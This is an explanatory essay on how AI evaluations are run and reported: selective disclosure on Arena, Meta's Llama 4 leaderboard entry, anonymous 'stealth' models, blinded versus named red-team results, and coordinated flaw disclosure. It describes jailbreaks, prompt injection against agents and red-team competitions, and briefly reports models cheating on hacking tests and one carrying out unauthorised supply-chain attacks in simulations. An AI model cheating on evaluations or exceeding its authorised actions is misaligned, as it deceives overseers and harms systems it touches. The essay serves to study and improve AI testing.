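Reiter (2025) gives an example of changed test conditions. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but o1 did much worse when Alejandro Cuadron ran the test. Reiter writes that OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

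There seems to be no documented case of a developer pressing an evaluator to change a score. But developers have the opportunity, because evaluators often depend on them for access or money. Arena, for example, supports itself by selling evaluations to customers that include the labs it ranks. These sales aren't evidence that labs influence the rankings, and the thousands of strangers who vote blind would be hard to influence. But Arena's staff know which company made each model, and they decide how often voters see it and when to retire it.

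### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers used Arena's option to test unreleased models under code names. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 code-named models to Meta in a sample of Chatbot Arena battles from January to March 2025. Meta tested all 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. The paper also traced ten models to Google and one to the startup Reka, and found none from academic labs. Meta had 43 models when Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images was included.

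Meta could see how its private versions had scored before choosing which to release, and the other scores stayed hidden. Singh and colleagues call this practice of publishing only favourable results "selective disclosure".

To test whether it helps, they entered two copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

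Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear.

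Private testing can also help a developer tune its models to the ranking, because Arena shares the conversations with the developer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on Arena's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with Arena's human voters.

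### How much is picking the best worth?

The benefit of picking the best score is easiest to calculate when all the versions are equally good. Suppose Marlow enters 27 versions of Kestrel, each with a true rating of 1,300. Each measured score differs from 1,300 by chance, with a standard error of 10 points. The average of the 27 scores should be close to 1,300, but the highest will almost certainly be above it:

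expected best score = true rating + standard error × expected maximum of 27 standard normal draws

The expected maximum is about 2.0, so the best score should be about 1,300 + 10 × 2.0 = 1,320. Marlow gains 20 points without improving anything. Most of that gain comes from the first few versions:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
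| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic, because the margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which is roughly two standard errors.

Published estimates of the gain vary more widely. Singh and colleagues report about 100 points from 10 versions, but about 50 points from 20 versions elsewhere in the same paper. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objected that they depend on how much variation the researchers built in. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the same arithmetic, that implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible because more votes make each score more precise.

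The two sides also disagree about what counts as an unfair gain. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues pointed out in response that real versions differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of Marlow's 27 versions vary around 1,300 with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the measurement error. The best score should then be about 1,328. Half of that 28-point gain is luck and half is real, because the winning version probably is better than the others. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

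Even the real half, 14 points, depends on having many attempts. If Denby's versions average 1,310 but it enters only one, Marlow will probably outrank it with a weaker family of models. Those 14 points may also reflect what Arena's voters like, such as a friendly tone, rather than what Kestrel's customers need.

If Arena collects as many votes after release as before and combines them, the part of the gain due to luck falls by about half. If it discards the early votes, that part disappears at once.

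A safety institute that tests each model only once has no such correction. Suppose Denby submits ten equally safe versions of Otter, each with a true attack success rate of 15%, and the institute makes 200 attempts on each. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the lowest result should be about 11%. If Denby is allowed to publish only that result, Otter will look safer than it is, even if every judge was blinded and scored every reply correctly.

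Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions privately and withdraw them. If a developer later releases one of these versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. In 2025, LMArena had promised the preliminary label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel.

The policy is stricter about models that are already public. Once Arena starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A developer can therefore keep a bad result private for an unreleased model but not for a public one. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

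### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for the Maverick version. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers then noticed that the ranked model wasn't the one people could download. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version optimised for chat.

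Meta responded that it experiments with many versions. No rule specifically prohibited customised models, as heise notes, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". But LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site.

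The plain version of Meta's Maverick ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. One user on X put it in 32nd place.

A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

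Blind voting did not prevent any of this. Voters chose between replies without seeing Meta's name, and they may well have preferred the experimental version's replies for good reasons. The error came afterwards, when readers mistook that version's score for the score of the model they could download.

An organiser can prevent this by testing the released version again. Arena currently requires a developer to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical if the developer offers the model to the public on Arena before its full release. It doesn't require this for other models tested in advance. For those, it relies on the new votes, which should expose a large difference as long as voters see the public version.

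Evaluators can check more directly when a model's weights are public. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs its own copy of a model from the official weights and measures how close other companies' services come to that copy's accuracy. It does this to find services that sacrifice accuracy for speed or cost, but the same comparison could expose a special version. If Marlow keeps Kestrel's weights private, outsiders cannot run their own copy.

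### Code names as a free trial

Anonymity can also protect the developer. Suppose Marlow enters an unreleased Kestrel 5 in a public ranking as "Grey Heron". Marlow can announce that the model was Kestrel 5 if it comes first, or withdraw it without damage to Marlow's reputation if it comes twentieth.

In April 2025, OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, began offering unreleased models to all its users under code names. OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025) introduced the first, Quasar Alpha, which was free to use in exchange for letting OpenRouter and the unnamed lab log every prompt and reply.

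Several Chinese companies did the same in 2026. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), lists Pony Alpha, an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, and Elephant Alpha, an Ant Group model. Both companies eventually claimed their models. Such a list can't show how often anonymous models do badly, because a company has little reason to claim a failure.

The main argument for these releases is that they produce feedback free of brand expectations. Some users will give a famous company's model extra chances, and others won't try a model from a company they don't know. When the model has a code name, users have to judge it by whether it can repair their code or finish a long task. The company also learns about problems its own benchmarks may miss, such as stopping halfway through a job.

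But users know much less than the developer does. When Ox Alpha appeared in August 2026, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page said of the model's maker only that it had chosen to remain anonymous. OpenRouter said the provider would keep users' prompts but not train on them, while OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, described a policy of keeping no data. A business deciding whether to upload its code would have had trouble finding out which policy applied.

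Early results for an anonymous model can also mislead. In one widely shared test, Ox Alpha passed about 8 of 10 software tasks, but in a later, larger test it passed about 63%. A model that passes 63% of tasks on average will pass at least 8 out of 10 about 22% of the time. If many people run small tests and share the most impressive results, the public sees the best of many scores even if the developer hasn't withheld any.

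Users guessed from technical clues that Ox Alpha came from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that they were right. They had wrongly guessed that Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, came from DeepSeek. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed*, Hunter Alpha's advertised size and ability to handle very long texts resembled what the Chinese press expected of DeepSeek's next model. It also gave the same training data cutoff date as DeepSeek's chatbot and did not name its maker when asked.

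A week later Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. By then the model had topped OpenRouter's usage charts. Free access and good performance may explain much of its popularity, but some people probably tried it because the code name let them think it came from DeepSeek, which had a more exciting reputation than Xiaomi.

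### When the developer doesn't know who is testing

An evaluator can also hide its own identity from the developer. If the institute buys access to Kestrel through an ordinary account, Marlow can't prepare a special version for it.

Artificial Analysis does something similar when it measures the speed and reliability of companies' services. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it uses a mix of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and access keys that companies supply for benchmarking.

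The institute could check for special treatment by using both kinds of access. Suppose it sends the same 200 attacks to Kestrel through a key from Marlow and through an ordinary account. If 12 attacks (6%) succeed through the key and 30 (15%) through the account, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The institute should alternate between the two during the same days, so that it doesn't mistake a model update for favouritism. It should also check whether the key came with different filters or settings by agreement.

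An ordinary account works only for products already on sale, and it gives the institute the same access as any other customer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how customer-level access hampered independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As with Fable 5.1, filters kept some test prompts from reaching the model. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and replies for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private questions.

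Terms of service are another obstacle. Developers commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, which is much of what red teamers do. Marlow could close the institute's account halfway through the test, and the institute might have to reveal itself to regain access. Asking for permission beforehand would protect the testers but alert Marlow to the test.

Marlow could instead agree in writing to allow tests from unnamed accounts at any time during the year, without learning which accounts or when. The institute would still need to spread its questions over several accounts and mix them with ordinary requests, because two hundred questions about poisons from one new customer would be easy to notice.

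## What can readers do with results that name no one?

After testing Kestrel and Otter, an evaluator still has to decide whether to name them in the results. Suppose the safety institute publishes only that attacks succeeded 9% of the time against Model A and 15% of the time against Model B. A customer who picks one of the two chatbots at random can expect a rate of 12%. With the names, the customer could choose Kestrel, where the rate is 9%. Leaving out the names matters much less to a ministry that only wants to know whether chatbots still explain how to make poisons.

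### Eight unlabelled systems at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people took part and produced 17,469 conversations. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes to do as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic error or insist that an invented mountain range exists.

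Everyone knew which companies had taken part, but the data didn't show which company's system had written which reply. In their transparency report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the analysts described this as a difficulty. The systems also weren't equivalent, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others a model with extra safety layers around it.

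Mixing results from such different systems can make one attack look better than another when it isn't. Suppose one system fails half the time and another a tenth of the time, whatever the attacker does. Participants happen to try role play 60 times on the weak system and 40 times on the strong one, and direct requests 40 times on the weak system and 60 times on the strong one. Role play then succeeds 34 times in 100 and direct requests 26 times, although neither works better than the other on either system.

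The analysts reported that role play and requests to "write a story" were among the successful strategies. This finding is plausible, and if participants were assigned to systems at random, imbalances like the one above would mostly even out over thousands of conversations. But a researcher couldn't tell why an attack had failed. A well-trained model might have refused, or a filter might have blocked a poorly trained model's reply.

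To correct for these differences, an analyst needs a consistent code name for each system and a short description, such as "research model, no filter". Neither has to include the company's name, although with only eight known participants a detailed description could reveal it.

The DEF CON analysts instead studied language models "as a class". They found, for example, that models given aggressive messages mostly matched the user's tone and did not radicalise the user further. Findings like this can be reported without naming the models, but they can hide a bad system. If eight systems share the conversations equally and one fails every time, 87.5% of the conversations will still look fine.

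### A 40-fold difference between two unnamed models

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, made a similar choice with much more information. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The report does not label any model or company because the institute wanted to show trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

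One of its main findings concerns safeguards against biological misuse. Expert red teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes and an already public vulnerability to find one for "Model A". Finding one for "Model B", which was tested six months later, took about 40 times the effort, because they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

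A hospital choosing a chatbot learns that leading systems can differ this much, but not which of these it is buying. It also can't reliably infer a model's resistance to attacks from its release date or general ability. UK AISI found large differences between very recent models from different providers. When it compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended most on how much effort the developer had put into its defences and which products it had chosen to protect with the best ones.

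Readers can't be sure how to interpret the 40-fold difference. If Models A and B came from the same company, that company greatly improved its safeguards in six months, but if they came from different companies, part of the difference may have existed all along. UK AISI knows whether the same company made both models and presents the result as progress, but nobody outside can check.

Even with the models' names, the hospital wouldn't have known everything, because UK AISI tested some models before release or with safeguards that differed from those in the public version.

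### Why evaluators leave names out

The most practical reason for hiding a model's identity is that developers can refuse to take part. A company might hesitate to let 2,244 strangers attack an unfinished research model if a newspaper could then rank it last. Companies may also share more about their systems and spend less time disputing results when nobody can connect those results to them.

A second worry is that a named result could guide criminals to the weakest system. This worry is strongest when the report also gives enough detail to repeat the attack and the developer hasn't yet fixed the flaw. If UK AISI had named Model A while the 10-minute attack still worked, criminals would have known which system to target. But that attack used a public vulnerability, so even without the name, someone could have tried it on 30 systems for 10 minutes each in only five hours. Naming Model B would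 help criminals little unless the evaluator also published the method for its seven-hour attack.

Leaving out names can also keep attention on problems that all developers share. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Readers can understand that finding without names, and a ranking beside it might have shifted attention to which developer did worst.

### What METR gave up for access

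METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has described this bargain in unusual detail. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, names the four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information.

In return, the companies kept some control over what the public would read. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or anonymized. It could also leave the project without an announcement if it had not yet approved any of that information. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text, although they had held that right for some of METR's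 earlier evaluations.

METR acknowledges that these terms had drawbacks. Companies removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

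Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary care. It creates bias only if flattering claims with equally weak support stay in, which readers can't check.

The silent exit may be more serious because it leaves no trace. Suppose the safety institute tests five companies on these terms and finds attack success rates of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 22%, an average of 10%. If the worst company leaves, the published average falls to 7%, though every remaining figure is correct. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but the terms would have concealed an exit. An evaluator could at least publish how many companies started, though in such a small industry readers might guess which one had left.

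METR believes it got more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier projects of this kind. That supports the case for flexible terms. But nobody offered the same companies stricter terms, so we don't know how much of the flexibility was necessary.

### A named evaluation and its critics

By contrast, CAISI, part of the US government's standards agency NIST, named the models it tested in results published on 30 September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

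The security results are specific enough to act on. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A company that uses R1-0528 to handle its email could add its own filters or switch to another model.

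The names also made the evaluation useful to politicians. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful, writing that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

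The evaluation drew a fierce reply from Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models, called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Behind the rhetoric are several objections that can be checked:

- CAISI used private benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce those results.
- It didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral, which also tend to have fewer safeguards.
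- It blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded copy, which doesn't have to send data anywhere.

The second objection is partly wrong, because anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss. But one such model isn't enough to show how much of the weakness is specific to DeepSeek. UK AISI has also found that open-weight models are especially hard to safeguard, which supports Hartford's point.

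The third objection also affects how to interpret the scores. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service. The 94% therefore applies to the model alone. DeepSeek's app, or another company's service with its own filters, could do better.

CAISI (2026) partly answered the complaint about private benchmarks in its next DeepSeek evaluation, which tested V4 Pro. It fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which included non-public tests, it performed more like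 GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

That gap supports the use of private questions. Outsiders still can't rerun those tests, so Hartford's objection about reproducibility stands. But the accusation that the result was rigged is harder to believe, since CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to run than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best.

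Hartford could make these objections only because CAISI had named the models. Naming them caused the argument, but it also gave critics the means to correct the findings. If CAISI had compared "Model A" with "Model B", no outsider could have asked why Llama was missing, looked up what DeepSeek claimed about its own model, or followed the change in costs from one evaluation to the next.

### Which models the institutes name

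The anonymity of the Trends Report was a choice for that publication, since UK AISI often names models elsewhere. UK AISI and its American counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. In 2026, UK AISI published results on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the leading closed ones.

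UK AISI also names models when the results are bad. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, and quoted GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview explaining their behaviour. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Naming models also helps readers judge the evidence. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, so readers know which models that analysis doesn't cover.

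None of these publications identifies Model A or Model B, so a buyer still doesn't know whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

An evaluator can also name some developers and not others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the report does not name, averaged 28.5 steps. Readers can judge how far Kimi K3 is behind the American group, but not whether one American model is far more dangerous than another.

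CAISI's choice of subjects is also uneven. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessments of both American and "adversary" systems among the centre's tasks. But the evaluations of particular models that NIST has listed since September 2025 are all of Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison. Even if each result is accurate, a reader who saw only these reports would learn much more about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

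### When database companies banned named results

For decades, database researchers have worked with results that don't name the products tested. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues compared the speed of several database systems and published the results with the products' names. Oracle's did badly. DeWitt later told eWeek that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, had called the head of his department and said DeWitt had to be fired.

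The university kept DeWitt, and Oracle changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), this "DeWitt clause" became standard among database companies and is a main reason research papers often compare anonymous systems. Databricks, which sells database software, was announcing that it had dropped its own clause. PlanetScale, another database company, has also dropped one, but Dicken notes in the company's announcement, *Transparency in benchmarking*, that many cloud companies still restrict benchmark comparisons.

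A paper that reports beating an anonymous commercial database by a factor of three is hard to use. The reader can't tell whether the researchers tested a current version, set it up well, or chose a product that anybody would consider buying.

DeWitt saw what happened both with and without a public contest between products. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt writes that the named comparison started "benchmark wars", in which each company published new figures with every release. The companies wasted some effort, but they also had to fix their weak points, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. DeWitt thinks people would probably have dismissed the benchmark as "an academic curiosity" if it hadn't named the products.

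For two later benchmarks, DeWitt and his colleagues tested only one system to avoid another fight. Neither benchmark caught on, and DeWitt concluded that being "gun shy was a mistake". This is one researcher's account of his own work, and he offers another possible explanation, which is that neither benchmark reduced a system to a single number. A rival benchmark that did so became very popular, and most companies then ran only the part that produced the number. Competition between named products can therefore push companies to improve whatever the published figure measures and neglect the rest.

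The comparison with AI is limited because a working attack on a named chatbot can do harm the same day, while knowing that Oracle is slow doesn't help criminals. DeWitt's experience is a good argument for naming products next to overall scores, such as an attack success rate or the hours an expert needed to succeed. It has little bearing on whether to publish the details of a flaw that can still be exploited.

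### What each reader can conclude

**The public** can learn from unnamed results that a problem exists and how widespread it is. UK AISI's finding that it could break every system it tested is enough for a voter to decide that safeguards need work. But people can't tell whether the chatbot on their phone is one of the weak ones, and they may guess wrongly. If most readers assume that Model B is Kestrel, they will blame Marlow for Otter's 15%.

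**Researchers** can study patterns across systems if the evaluator keeps the code names consistent and describes what each system included. They can't rerun a test on a model they can't identify, or combine results from two publications when "Model B" in one may be "Model A" in the other. UK AISI could calculate how weakly ability and safeguards were related because it knew which model was which. Other researchers would need the same information to check the calculation or add newer models. Gray Swan avoided this problem by publishing most of its results under real names after the blinded testing ended.

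**Regulators** can use unnamed results to decide what to require. One leading system withstood experts for more than seven hours, which suggests that a minimum well above 10 minutes is achievable, at least for biological misuse. To enforce that minimum, a regulator has to know which company fell short. The evaluator may be able to share the name privately if its agreement with the company allows this.

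**Buyers** lose the most when results are anonymous, because they have to choose between particular products. A report that doesn't name the models can still help them decide what to ask suppliers. A hospital, for example, could ask each supplier how long outside experts took to break the version it is selling, and which safeguards were on at the time.

If the safety institute tells each company its own result and lets the company share it, Marlow has good reason to show the hospital its 9%. Denby then has to show its 15% or explain why it won't, and the hospital can draw its own conclusion from a refusal. This works only if the institute will confirm the figures, since otherwise Denby could claim to be Model A.

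## How does a flaw found in an unnamed model get fixed?

Suppose a blinded tester at the safety institute finds that Model B gives out a poison recipe when the request is hidden in a spreadsheet. Model B is Otter 2, so Denby has to fix it. For that to happen, somebody has to know which model Model B is, but it doesn't have to be the tester.

### From discovery to repair

Software security has a routine for handling flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, and the company gets time to fix it before the public hears about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders made companies release software fixes much faster.

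For the spreadsheet attack, the routine would have six steps. Each can fail if nobody passes on the model's name, and most can also fail if the exact version is missing:

| Step | Without the name | With the name but not the version |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible report | Nobody else can rerun the attack | A rerun may reach a different version |
| Right recipient | The report has nowhere to go | Denby receives it |
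| Deadline | Nobody is bound by it | Denby can agree to one |
| Fix | Denby doesn't know it has a problem | Denby may look in the wrong place |
| Retest | The institute can't find the repaired model | An unrelated update may look like a fix |
| Public notice | Users don't know whether it affects them | Users of older versions can't tell |

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one bad reply isn't enough for a reproducible report. The institute might instead report that the attack worked in 30 of 200 attempts, and include the prompts, settings and dates. The retest also needs many attempts. An attack that works 15% of the time has about a 20% chance of failing ten times in a row, so an unfixed model could easily pass a retest of ten attempts. Fifty failed attempts in a row would be much more convincing evidence of a fix.

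The tester can stay blinded throughout, because the access manager has the list that matches code names to products and can send the report to Denby and arrange the retest. The institute can also blind the retest by mixing old and new transcripts, so that the judge doesn't know which ones should be better. The routine fails only if the organiser has no such list or has promised not to use it.

### When the organiser passes the findings on

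In Gray Swan's second competition, published in March 2026, the attackers saw only code names and the organisers distributed the results. Dziemian and colleagues describe who received what:

| Recipient | Data |
|---|---|
| Partner AI companies | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Everything |
| The public | The testing software, plus 95 attacks on Qwen |

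The organisers' automated judges decided what counted as a successful attack. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. But the system could judge more than 67,000 submissions, far too many for a panel of people.

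Companies therefore received thousands of working attacks from people who didn't know whose models they were breaking. It isn't clear whether every company whose model was tested received them. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the labs that helped design the scenarios, but not Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break.

The terms also kept companies from seeing attacks found on their rivals' closed models. This matters because the attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 later worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. OpenAI would have received such an attack only if somebody had also used it against an OpenAI or open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI could see the overlap. CAISI says it will use the data to improve its own measurements and advise on future competitions, but it doesn't mention warning other developers.

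The terms specify who gets the data, but not how soon anyone has to fix the flaws. A deadline would achieve less for open-weight models. Alibaba, for example, can release a repaired Qwen, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

Smaller research groups can also share names selectively. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, describes two sets of files. The public set contains cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. The restricted set contains the full transcripts and a list of the provider behind each model. It goes to peer reviewers and to the affected providers, who can use it to fix and retest their models. The researchers can also give each recipient a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the restricted files. Anyone who later receives the files can use the code to check that nobody has altered them.

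### When testers know the model

At DEF CON 32 in August 2024, the testers knew they were attacking OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund.

Because everyone knew which model was being tested, the organisers could define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits stated in its model card, a public description of what the model is for and how well it performs. Participants also had to prove that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, as CSET (2024) notes.

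The card promised, for example, that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic reply wouldn't contradict that, but ten in 100 would be good evidence of a flaw, since a model that refused exactly 95% of such questions would fail on ten or more out of 100 less than 3% of the time.

A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports to accept. It sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because they gave another example of a known weakness rather than showing a systematic one. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. By the end of that day, it had stopped paying for single jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer who had received $50 payments was frustrated by the change but kept discussing reports with the panel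 and eventually earned $2,350.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission after asking OLMo for help with laws that don't exist. Shea-Blymyer's account for CSET describes how OLMo confidently summarised an imaginary Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation". The panel liked the first report, which used eight prompts, but asked for 20. After Shea-Blymyer supplied the rest, the Allen Institute added a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice but was not a substitute for a qualified professional.

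That warning may have helped careful users, but OLMo could still invent laws. Only the documentation changed during the event, though McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of the model to benefit from the reports.

The arrangement also had a conflict of interest, because the developer's side wrote the card's claims and then judged whether the model had failed to meet them. A company could reduce its number of "flaws" by claiming less. Here the organisers deliberately made the claims too ambitious, and volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but a company protecting a commercial product might be less generous.

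Participants knew the model's name but not everything about the system they were testing. OLMo ran with a separate safety filter, WildGuard. When the filter detected a harmful request, it asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. While processing reports, the panel discovered that this setup was more permissive than expected and made jailbreaks easier. Participants hadn't seen these details or another document that already ruled out using OLMo for legal advice.

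The two events differed in too many ways to show whether knowing a model's name leads to better fixes. The competition produced far more attacks, while DEF CON let people explain a failure to the developer and improve their evidence. An organiser could combine some of these advantages by giving blinded testers the developer's promises with the name removed, and by relaying questions between the testers and the developer. The institute might tell testers, for example, that "Model B should never give instructions for making a poison".

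### Flaws that several developers share

DEF CON 32 hosted a trial of coordinated flaw disclosure, a proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) to adapt the disclosure process used in software security to AI. Software disclosure usually deals with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but an AI flaw can also be something that harms an ordinary user, such as invented legal advice.

Longpre and others' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. Their later paper, *FLARE-AI*, builds on that work and defines a flaw as any condition that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

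Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, because laws differ between places. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. If a report identifies the model only as "Claude", the developer can't tell whether the problem occurred on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product.

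Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to complete a separate form for each one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so reporting the flaw only to Denby may leave Marlow's users exposed.

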